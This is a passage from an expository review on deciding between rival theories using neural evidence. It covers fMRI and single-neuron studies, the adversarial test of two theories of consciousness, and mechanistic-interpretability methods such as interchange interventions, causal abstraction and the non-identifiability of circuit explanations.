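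Mack, Preston and Love (2013) made a comparison of this general kind in *Decoding the brain's algorithm for categorization from its neural implementation*. As Heit describes it, they assessed how well each model's internal representations matched patterns of brain activity. The activity fitted the exemplar model better. The researchers had to assume that some pattern of activity would vary with the internal state of the correct model, but they did not need to know in advance what any region does. Their assumption is weaker than most of those in the *Cortex* forum.

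This result counted against a stated rival, the prototype model, at least for this task. But Mack and his colleagues compared the two models as alternatives, and people might use both. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* (2022) reports that earlier fMRI studies had found signs of exemplars in the occipital, frontal and parietal lobes, and signs of prototypes in the front of the hippocampus and the lower middle part of the frontal lobe. In *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior* (2026), a study of concept learning in autistic adolescents, activity fitted the prototype model in four clusters and the exemplar model in only one. The task and the volunteers were different, so this doesn't overturn the 2013 result, but it makes it less likely that everyone categorises everything by comparing it with remembered examples.

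### Ramps or steps in parietal cortex

Recordings from single neurons are much faster and more precise than fMRI, but they have not always made it easier to decide between theories. One long dispute is about how monkeys decide which way a field of dots is moving. Only some of the dots move together, and the monkey reports their direction by looking at one of two targets. Researchers recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal lobe where many neurons become active before the monkey looks at a particular place.

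*Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* (2012) describes how a neuron's average firing rate ramped up before the monkey looked at the target that the neuron represented. The rate rose faster when more of the dots moved together, but reached the same level just before the eye movement regardless of how many did. This looked like direct support for drift diffusion, the theory that people and monkeys add up noisy evidence until it reaches a limit.

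However, researchers had averaged over many trials, and a neuron that never ramps can produce a ramp on average. Suppose it fires 10 times a second and then jumps to 50. On four trials, it jumps after 200, 400, 600 and 800 milliseconds. The average rate climbs from 10 to 20, 30, 40 and 50, although the neuron never fired at 20, 30 or 40. With more trials, the climb would look smooth. If clearer motion makes the neuron jump earlier, the average will also rise faster. The two results that seemed to show gradual accumulation are therefore about as likely if each neuron jumps once per trial as if it ramps.

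The two patterns should look different on single trials. Halfway through the climb in average firing rate, a neuron that jumps fires at 10 spikes per second on some trials and 50 on others, while a neuron that ramps fires at about 30 on all of them. But in a tenth of a second, these rates produce an average of only one, five and three spikes, and the actual number varies so much by chance that researchers can't tell which pattern a trial follows by looking at it. They have to fit a statistical model of each pattern to the timing of the spikes.

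Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* that a jump described most of the neurons better than a ramp. Michael Shadlen and colleagues objected in 2016 that this conclusion depended on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence. In many early experiments, the dots stayed on the screen for a fixed time, and the monkeys probably often decided before the dots disappeared. If a neuron's firing rate ramps briefly and then levels off, a jump may seem to fit better when the analysis includes the level part.

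The choice of statistical model can also change the answer. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* classified dopamine signals before a movement as ramps in about half of single trials and as steps in the other half. It cites earlier work on artificial data, where the correct answer was known, which suggested that different assumptions about random variation could lead to opposite classifications.

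They then tried several other tests, including one that compared when the signal crossed different thresholds. A signal that jumps crosses a low threshold and a high one at almost the same moment, while one that ramps crosses the high one later. The tests favoured slow ramps, but they used dopamine signals from a different task, so the results don't show what happens in LIP.

The theory may also not be about single neurons. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* (2022) points out that a population can ramp even when its individual neurons step. If a hundred neurons jump at different moments during one decision, their total activity rises gradually. A region receiving input from all of them could use this total as a running count of the evidence. So even if Latimer and his colleagues were right about the neurons, the monkeys might still have accumulated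 evidence gradually.

To test this, researchers need to record many LIP neurons at once during a single decision. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) explains that the useful neurons, those that represent the same place, are scattered through LIP with little or no order, so older equipment could rarely record many of them together. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, overcame this problem with newer probes. They combined the activity of the recorded neurons into a single number at each moment. On individual decisions, this number drifted upwards or downwards with random fluctuations, as drift diffusion predicts, and was related to what the monkey chose and how quickly.

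The new recordings strengthened the theory of gradual accumulation and weakened its rival as an account of the population's activity, though some individual neurons may still step. These recordings helped because researchers measured the quantity that the two theories disagree about. Earlier, they had to infer it from an average over trials or from one neuron at a time.

Researchers are now using similar recordings to divide a decision into parts. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026) reports recordings of 3,566 LIP neurons from two monkeys over 31 sessions. The monkeys looked at one target to report that they had finished deciding, then at another to report the direction. This task separates the end of the decision from the eye movement that expresses it, which the original task did not.

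### Two theories of consciousness

In the LIP dispute, researchers argued afterwards about which period to analyse and which statistical models to use. The Cogitate Consortium tried to avoid this by having supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agree on their predictions before they saw the results. They worked with researchers who supported neither theory. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the outcome.

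According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Supporters think that the network responsible for consciousness is probably towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain suddenly amplifies information about it (called "ignition") and broadcasts that information through a large network in which the prefrontal cortex is central.

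The two sides agreed on three sets of predictions about what happens when somebody sees a picture.

| What researchers measured | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the picture | Strongest at the back of the brain, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal activity | Present in the prefrontal cortex |
| Activity over time | Continues at the back of the brain for as long as the picture is visible | A prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears |
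| Synchrony between areas | Sustained, between early visual areas and areas that respond to faces or objects | Brief, between the face or object areas and the prefrontal cortex |

Of the 256 people who took part, 120 had fMRI scans, 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of neural activity from outside the head, and 34 were patients with epilepsy who had electrodes inside their skulls. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, facing left, right or forwards. In each block they looked out for two particular items, so the researchers could also examine responses to pictures that people saw clearly but didn't need for the task. Researchers who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data. For fMRI and MEG, they used a third of the participants to refine the analysis and tested the predictions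 on the others.

The prefrontal cortex contained some information about the pictures. Using the electrode data, a classifier could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy from prefrontal activity and over 95% from activity at the back of the brain. But the workspace theory also required the prefrontal cortex to carry information about which way a face was pointing, since people could see this too. The electrodes detected no such information there, and the data favoured its absence by factors of between 5 and 9. Accuracy with MEG was 35%, compared with 33% for guessing, and even this small effect may have leaked from the back of the brain. All three methods could detect the direction at the back of the brain.

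Adding prefrontal activity to activity from the back of the brain did not improve the classifier. This matched a prediction of integrated information theory, but it doesn't favour that theory over workspace theory. Workspace theorists think the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information already present elsewhere, so they expected no improvement either.

The predictions about time separated the theories more clearly. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture, which was enough for integrated information theory to pass. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the pair of bursts that workspace theory predicted, one when the picture appeared and one when it disappeared. Many recorded only the first. The same analysis found pairs of bursts at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it was able to detect them. The result is awkward for workspace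 theorists because people's experience clearly changes when a picture gives way to a blank screen.

The results did not fully support integrated information theory either. Only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces recorded sustained activity. Information about the direction of a face faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen longer and people could presumably still see which way it pointed.

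Neither theory passed the test of synchrony. Activity in early visual areas was synchronised with activity in the face and object areas only briefly and at low frequencies, and most of this was a direct response to the picture appearing. This was the most serious failure for integrated information theory, because its supporters believe that the connections in a network help to determine what a person experiences. But only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the researchers may have missed some synchrony.

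The electrode recordings also did not show the predicted synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and the face and object areas. A different measure, which the researchers had not chosen in advance as the main test, did show brief connections with the prefrontal cortex at about the right time. This gives the workspace theory some support, but less than the same result from the agreed measure would have.

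A failed prediction counts against a theory, but it supports a rival only if the result was more likely under the rival. Suppose the timing results had a probability of 0.5 under integrated information theory and 0.1 under the workspace theory, which would favour integrated information theory by 5 to 1. Suppose also that the lack of sustained synchrony had a probability of 0.1 under integrated information theory and 0.4 under the workspace theory, which would favour the workspace theory by 4 to 1. If the two results are independent, together they favour integrated information theory by only 1.25 to 1, even though each theory made one of the results improbable. The real ratios are unknown, and Ferrante and colleagues say that researchers urgently need a formal way to combine such results.

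They declined to name a winner. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* (2023), written after the team first made its results public, was less cautious, judging that integrated information theory had not won but that its rival "certainly did worse". This seems a fair reading of the results on timing and face orientation. It is less convincing as a verdict on the theories as a whole, because other theories also place consciousness at the back of the brain, and some of the same findings would support them.

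The study doesn't quite meet Coltheart's criterion, since both sets of predictions came from claims about the brain. Ferrante and colleagues say they could not easily test the mathematical or computational core of either theory, so they tested where and how each theory's supporters think the brain implements that core. They recognised that a theorist could change the proposed brain areas and keep the core. For instance, workspace theorists could decide that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts categories such as "face" but not details such as direction. Agreeing on predictions in advance makes such changes easy to see but doesn't prevent them.

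Supporters of each theory wrote their own interpretation of the results to accompany the consortium's. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), workspace theorists have also published their own reading of the data. Researchers from both camps have since joined another test of the two theories, in monkeys and mice. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Ferrante and colleagues had noted that their study lacked single-neuron recordings and that animal experiments could complement it.

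## How can rival accounts of a neural network be tested from the inside?

The researchers who tested two theories of consciousness could not easily examine the computation that either theory describes. In an artificial neural network, by contrast, researchers can read and change every activation exactly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a field that tries to find out which algorithms networks carry out. Researchers in this field can build a network that follows an algorithm they chose and check whether a method of analysis finds it, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

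Access to every activation in a network doesn't tell researchers which activations correspond to which steps of an algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. We could write down every activation for 1 + 2 + 3, and the arithmetic that produced it, without learning whether the network adds *a* and *b* first or *b* and *c* first. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. The difficulty is finding a simple algorithm that describes them faithfully. Any claim that certain activations stand for a certain step is a bridging assumption, much like those fMRI researchers need, but in a neural network researchers can test it by experiment.

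### Reading a value and using it

One way to look for the order of addition is to train a probe to read *a* + *b* from the activations, but the probe can succeed even when the network does not add *a* and *b* first. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example, a tiny network with three internal units. The first computes *a* + *b*, the second adds all three numbers in one step, and the third copies *c*. The output depends only on the second unit. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can read *a* + *b* perfectly from the first unit, but deleting that unit would never change an answer.

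A probe can also do part of the computation itself. If some activations hold *a* and *b* separately, a probe that takes a weighted sum of them can produce *a* + *b* by giving each a weight of 1, even if the network never adds them. The probe would therefore succeed under either account on any layer that still carries the original numbers, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that probes can succeed even on networks with random weights.

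The same problem arises in larger networks. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". One systematic method is to compare matching phrases, such as "baker" and "angry baker", and then combine the results. The researchers could use probes to decode the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location they examined, but changing the activations showed that BERT used this information at only a few.

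### Copying a value from one input to another

The researchers changed the activations with interchange interventions, which require two inputs, called the base and the source, and a chosen set of activations, called the site. Researchers run the network on the source and save the activations at the site. They then run the network on the base, but replace the activations at the site with the saved ones. *pyvene* (2024), which describes a software library for such experiments, uses "The capital of Spain is" as a base and "The capital of Italy is" as a source. If the site encodes the country, and the network uses that information to answer, the output should change from Madrid to Rome.

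For the adding network, the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 0, 7). The unmodified network outputs 6 for the base and 11 for the source.

| What the site holds | Value copied from the source | Output for the base |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| *b* + *c* | 0 + 7 = 7 | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| The whole answer | 4 + 0 + 7 = 11 | 11 |
| Nothing relevant | None | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

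An output of 7 favours the account in which the network adds *a* and *b* first, and 8 favours the other. An output of 11 favours neither, because in both accounts the network must hold the whole answer somewhere before it responds. In the tiny network where the probe gave a misleading result, copying the unit for *a* + *b* would leave the output at 6, and copying the unit with the complete sum would change it to 11.

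Whether a swap can separate the accounts depends on the inputs. With (4, 0, 7) as the source, every possible combination of copied numbers gives a different output. For instance, copying a site that held only *a* would give 9, and copying one that held only *c* would give 10. With (2, 3, 4) as the source, the swap could not separate the accounts, because copying a site that held *a* + *b* would give 5 + 3 = 8, and copying one that held *b* + *c* would give 1 + 7 = 8.

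An output of 7 could also come from a site that holds *a* and *b* separately, before the network has added them. To check for this, researchers can copy smaller parts of the site. If copying one part gives 9, that part carries *a* alone, so the site still holds the separate numbers. An output of 6 can mislead too, because the network may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere and use that copy instead.

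An interchange intervention resembles Henson's forward inference. Researchers start from rival accounts, work out what each implies for a pair of inputs, and don't have to know beforehand what the site does. But in forward inference they only record activity, which may play no part in the task, whereas an interchange intervention shows that the output depends on the site. The prediction is also much more specific, because each account predicts a particular number rather than a difference in kind between two brain regions.

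Researchers have to propose a site, which Henson didn't have to do, although a computer can try thousands. But they can test weak systematicity, which he had to assume. If a network held *a* + *b* at one site for some inputs and at a different site for others, the researchers would see many of the swaps fail.

### Scoring an account over many swaps

One swap could give the right number by luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network and the algorithm agree. The resulting score is called interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

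IIA = (1/|*D*|) × Σ 1[*N*(*x*, *y*) = *A*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *D* is the set of pairs, |*D*| is the number of pairs, *x* is the base and *y* is the source. *N*(*x*, *y*) is the network's output for the base after researchers copy the site from the source. *A*(*x*, *y*) is the algorithm's output after they copy the corresponding variable. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and Σ adds these values over all the pairs. If the outputs are equal for 150 of 200 pairs, the score is 0.75.

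If *a*, *b* and *c* are whole numbers from 1 to 10 and we pick the bases and sources at random, the two orders of addition predict the same output for 6.7% of the pairs. A site that holds *a* + *b*, and nothing else that affects the output, would therefore score 1 on the account that adds *a* and *b* first and about 0.07 on the other. A site that holds nothing relevant would also score about 0.07 on either account, because the first sum is sometimes the same in the source and the base.

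These accidental matches are much more common in a task with only three possible answers, such as judging pairs of sentences. In the BERT experiments, Geiger and colleagues therefore reported success rates only for swaps that should have changed the answer. They also took 1,000 examples, tried every ordered pair as base and source, and looked for the largest group in which every swap agreed with the algorithm. BERT, which got 88% of the test problems right, had much larger groups than an older type of network that got 46% right. This is good evidence that BERT compares phrases on some inputs, but it doesn't show how BERT handles the others.

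Partial scores are hard to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask what it would mean if 70% of swaps succeeded. The account might be mostly right, or it might be completely misleading but still often predict the correct output. Scoring a rival on the same swaps helps, because a score of 0.7 is much more informative when the rival scores 0.07 than when it scores 0.65. Even a perfect score does not exclude a rival, since Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found small networks in which several incompatible algorithms each scored 1.

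### What it means for a network to follow an algorithm

The theory behind these tests is called causal abstraction. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The network's variables are its activations. The algorithm that adds *a* and *b* first has five variables: the three inputs, the intermediate sum and the output. An alignment assigns a group of activations to each variable in the algorithm and specifies how to convert those activations into the variable's value.

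The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. In the first, we change some of the network's activations, let it finish running, and translate the outcome into the algorithm's terms. In the second, we translate the change, apply it to the algorithm, and let the algorithm finish running. In symbols, τ(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>) = *H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>, where *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the network after change *i*, *H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub> is the algorithm after the translated change, and τ and ω are the translations of outcomes and changes. The algorithm may leave out many activations, group others together, and treat slightly different values as the same. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers studying large language models aim only for an approximate match.

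Variables can share neurons. Suppose a network stores two quantities, *p* and *q*, by setting one neuron to *p* + *q* and another to *p* − *q*. If the base input has *p* = 3 and *q* = 1, the neurons hold 4 and 2. If the source input has *p* = 5 and *q* = 2, they hold 7 and 3. Copying either neuron's value from source to base would transfer a mixture of *p* and *q*. To copy *p* alone, researchers have to work out *p* and *q* from the neurons, replace the base's *p* with 5, and convert back, which gives 6 and 4.

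Researchers rarely know the right conversion in advance. A method called distributed alignment search finds one by adjusting the conversion until as many swaps as possible produce the algorithm's answer. Because the search adjusts the conversion in the account's favor, researchers should score the result on pairs of inputs that the search hasn't used.

### Two warnings about access and control

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, had similar access to a computer chip. They applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early computers such as the Apple I, using a simulation that gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could judge how much each method revealed. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and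 Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed transistors from a simulated chip one at a time and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. Those transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that happen to matter for one game and not another, so a neuroscientist who concluded that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor would be wrong. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the result is a double dissociation, even though the chip has no separate system for each game. An analysis of the wiring also sorted the transistors into several types, although the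 chip physically has only one.

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure but not how the chip processes information. This is a strong warning against expecting more data to produce a theory. It is weaker evidence on whether recordings can decide between existing theories, because the lesion experiments did not compare two accounts of the chip. Jonas and Kording thought the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. If researchers had two rival algorithms for a narrow task, they could predict what a particular change should do under each.

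The other warning is that successfully editing a fact in a language model does not confirm where the model stores it. Researchers often try to locate a fact, edit the model there, and treat the new answer as confirmation that they found the right place. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that locating a fact did not predict where to edit it, and that editing elsewhere could work better. They point out that a successful edit does not show that the located component was necessary for the change, that it was the best place to make it, or that stronger evidence of location leads to more successful editing.

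A successful edit supports a claimed location only if the edit would have been less likely to succeed had the fact been stored elsewhere. Similarly, putting a new label on a misaddressed envelope will get the letter to the right house wherever the sender keeps their address book. Hase and colleagues' result doesn't prove that the original locations were wrong either, since the best place to override a fact may differ from the place where the model normally retrieves it.

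### Networks with known algorithms

Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on artificial systems whose workings are known. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network whose weights they set by hand. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The network checks each pair separately and then checks whether the two results agree. Four neurons hold the result for each pair.

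Suppose the base is two triangles followed by a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". If we copy in the values of the first pair's four neurons from a source input that begins with a square and a triangle, neither result is a match, and the answer should become "true". The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each intermediate result. The researchers used code to confirm that the network and the algorithm agree on every such swap, and on every swap that changes both results at once.

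Another network of the same kind was trained instead of having its weights set. Looking at the weights didn't reveal whether it had learned this algorithm, but distributed alignment search found a conversion that made the algorithm fit. A trained network is a weaker test of the method because nobody knows independently what it has learned.

Setting weights by hand is practical only for very small networks. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, automates this by translating a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. Researchers could compile two programs that always give the same answers but reach them by different steps, and then check whether a method can tell the networks apart.

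Repeating this with many compiled networks would let researchers estimate a likelihood ratio instead of guessing it. Suppose a method reports "*a* and *b* first" for 95 of 100 networks that do add in that order, and for 10 of 100 that don't. That report is then 9.5 times as likely for a network that adds in that order as for one that doesn't. The ratio may be too high for trained networks, because they often spread a variable over many neurons and mix it with others, while a compiler can give each variable its own place.

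Researchers can also train a network to follow a chosen algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that uses interchange interventions during training. The network learns both to give correct answers and to respond to swaps of internal activity as the algorithm would. Its weights are learned, as in an ordinary network, but researchers know which algorithm it should contain and can measure how well the training worked.

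### Tests since 2025

Pîslar and colleagues tested the rival orders of addition in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. They trained it until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then used distributed alignment search on each layer to look for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair and the complete sum.

Accounts in which the numbers were still separate fitted well up to layer 4. By layer 11, only the account with the complete sum fitted well. Between those layers, *a* + *b* fitted better than *b* + *c* or *a* + *c*, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can use *a* but not *c* while processing *b*. This favours adding *a* and *b* first over the other two orders. But *a* + *b* fitted only partly, so the network doesn't seem to follow this order neatly for every input.

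The account with the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, including the early ones where the numbers were still separate. Copying all three numbers changes the output to the source's answer whether or not the network has added them yet. Pîslar and colleagues call this account trivial because it always fits and gives no information about the intermediate steps.

The researchers also tried combined accounts, in which the network holds different intermediate results for different inputs. These described more inputs at high levels of accuracy than any single account could. In a second task, with 64 logical expressions, one combined account fitted 75% of the inputs perfectly, while none of its component accounts fitted more than half. But the researchers assigned inputs to accounts using the same swaps they used for scoring, which gave combined accounts more chances to fit. Testing the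 accounts on new inputs would be a fairer comparison.

Swapping the final answer is similarly uninformative in other experiments. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) examined sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". According to an earlier account, some components suppress the repeated name, and others then copy the remaining name to the output. The paper compared the unmodified model, a version trained to concentrate this behaviour in a small circuit, and a control version. Swapping the output of the copying components gave scores of 0.995, 0.995 and 0.985, respectively. Swapping the earlier, suppressing step gave 0.645, 0.930 and 0.735, so only this swap showed that the account fitted the concentrated version much better than the other two.

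*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports swapping all the activations at the position where a model makes its prediction. Each swap replaced the activations from a base input with those from a source input. In layers 0 to 2, this never made the model give the source input's answer. At the best layer, it did so in 92% to 98% of cases in the larger models, about as often as the models answered correctly without any swap. The failures in layers 0 to 2 show that a swap doesn't succeed automatically. But the high scores are little evidence of how the models reached the answer, because a site that simply held the finished answer would also produce them.

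Some recent searches have found almost nothing. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry, the digit that people take to the next column in written addition. The researchers looked for it in two versions of a model, one of which was trained further after its initial phase. They used 1,024 pairs of problems to find an alignment between the carry and the model's internal activity, and kept 64 for the final test. Swapping the supposed carry produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% of the final pairs for one version and 12.5% for the other.

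These scores count against the claim that the models hold a carry in the places searched, but only to the extent that the search would have found one if it existed. Researchers could estimate how likely that is by running the same search on a network built to use a carry. If the search found the carry there, its failure in the language models would be much stronger evidence.

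## Can incompatible accounts fit the same network equally well?

A perfect score on interchange interventions decides between two accounts of a network only if the other account can't also get a perfect score. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence allows only one value for it. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues call the explanation of a network's behaviour identifiable if exactly one account meets the standards researchers have set. Papers in the field often refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there could be only one. To test this assumption, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively.

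### An exhaustive search

Researchers usually look for an explanation in one of two ways. Some first find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then work out what each unit in it does. Others start from an algorithm and search the network for activations that could hold its intermediate values, scoring each candidate with interchange interventions.

Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, and interpretations of those circuits, in a network that had learned exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept an interpretation if the gates fitted together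 from the inputs to the output. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

For the other method, the researchers chose two algorithms that compute XOR and searched for units that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. Both algorithms had perfect scores. After they dropped matches that were only narrower versions of others, 159 "perfect minimal mappings" remained, each placing one of the two algorithms in the network.

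In an even smaller network, one unit can be interpreted as two different gates. Unit 1 adds the two inputs. Unit 2 doubles their sum, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. The output is three times unit 1 minus twice unit 2, which gives XOR.

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

To interpret a unit as a gate, we must choose a boundary above which its value counts as "true". With a boundary of 0.5 for unit 1 and 2 for unit 2, unit 1 computes OR and unit 2 computes AND. The output is then "OR but not AND", which is XOR. If the boundaries are instead 1.5 and 0.5, unit 1 computes AND and unit 2 computes OR, and the output is still "OR but not AND". The two interpretations assign different gates to the units, but both fit the network on every input.

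Interchange interventions can distinguish between them. Suppose the base input has one 0 and one 1, and we copy unit 1's value from a source input with two 1s. Unit 1 now holds 2 and unit 2 still holds 1, so the output is 6 − 2 = 4, which counts as 1. If unit 1 computes OR, then OR is true and AND is false, so the output should be 1. If unit 1 computes AND, both gates are true and the output should be 0. The AND interpretation of unit 1 fails whenever the base and source have different numbers of 1s, while the OR interpretation never fails. Méloux and colleagues checked their circuit interpretations only against the network's normal activity, so many of the 45,500 might fail under swaps like this one.

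### How much the accounts disagree

Méloux and colleagues call two accounts incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different units. Cognitive theories don't specify where a process happens, so only disagreements about the algorithm matter when choosing between them.

The paper's appendix lists every match for another XOR network of the same size. Of 56 logical formulas for XOR, four fitted this network perfectly, in 12 placements. One of the four is "A or B, and not both", and another is "not (both or neither)". These two formulas fit the same pairs of units. A unit that stands for "A or B" in one formula stands for "neither A nor B" in the other, which is the same interpretation with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two formulas form a similar pair, but after computing XOR they check again that at least one input is 1. So the four formulas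 amount to two algorithms, which differ only in this redundant check.

The other 52 formulas failed. If one theorist had proposed a formula that fitted and another a formula that failed, the swaps would have supported the first theorist's formula, even though other formulas also fitted. Researchers therefore don't need identifiability to decide between two stated theories. It still matters, though, because in the network with 85 circuits, both algorithms that the researchers had picked in advance passed.

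### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues found more accounts in larger networks. A larger network has more places to put an algorithm, but training could have left most of it unused. When the size of the hidden layers increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of algorithm mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

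Training on several tasks at once instead reduced the number of accounts. In networks with three units per layer and up to six logic gates to learn, the number fell as the researchers went from one task to four, with no reliable change after that. They had expected this, since a network that needs its units for many purposes has fewer to spare. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks did, but they are also much larger, and these experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

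The researchers also trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. It had two layers of 128 units each, followed by three layers of three units each. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last three layers alone, so the complete network must have at least that many if it has any. The ambiguity therefore isn't confined to logic gates. However, the layers they searched were as small as before, and they counted circuits without checking whether these followed different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may turn out differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

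### What counts as an alignment

The number of accounts that fit also depends on how freely researchers may convert activations into an algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation, a linear conversion in which each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones. Even this can be too permissive. Suppose a network adds *a*, *b* and *c* in one step, rather than starting with *a* + *b* or *b* + *c*. For the base (1, 2, 3), we can describe the activations just as well by the sum *a* + *b* = 3, the difference *a* − *b* = −1, and *c* = 3. If the source is (4, 0, 7), we replace the sum with 4 and keep the other two values. Converting back gives 1.5, 2.5 and 3, and the network outputs 7, as it would if it added *a* and *b* first. Doing the same with *b* + *c* gives 1, 3 and 4, and the network outputs 8, as it would if it added *b* and *c* first. Both accounts would score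 perfectly on every swap, even though the network computes neither intermediate sum.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few conditions, every algorithm for a task can fit every network that performs the task if the conversion can take any reversible form. The possible inputs must form a list, which can be infinite. Each layer must respond differently to different inputs, and some setting of its activations must produce each possible output. The network also needs enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

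Under these conditions, the conversion can work as a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so the conversion can identify the input from its pattern and assign whatever value the algorithm would hold for that input. After a swap, the conversion can select activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The conversion then implements the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct.

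The proof doesn't cover networks that fail at the task, but the experiments do. On Geiger and colleagues' task of comparing two pairs, Sutter and colleagues used a flexible conversion to reach over 80% accuracy on swaps in networks with random weights. They also tested the Pythia family of language models on completing sentences with the right name, as in the Mary and John example. The algorithm they tested for first works out the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose the answer. The two smallest models never learned this task, yet the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size. If a perfect score is equally likely whether or not a network follows the algorithm, the likelihood ratio is 1.

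These alignments failed on names that hadn't appeared in the search. Testing an alignment on new pairs of inputs is therefore not enough, because those pairs may reuse names from the search. To show that a model tracks the order of names, a researcher should test the alignment on names it wasn't fitted to, and preferably on new kinds of sentence as well.

The usual solution is to allow only linear conversions. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear alignment improved roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. A high linear score was therefore much more informative than a high score with a flexible conversion. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. If a network holds an intermediate value in a non-linear form,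 a linear search will miss it, and researchers may reject the correct algorithm. An older approach, which assigns each variable its own neurons, requires even stronger assumptions.

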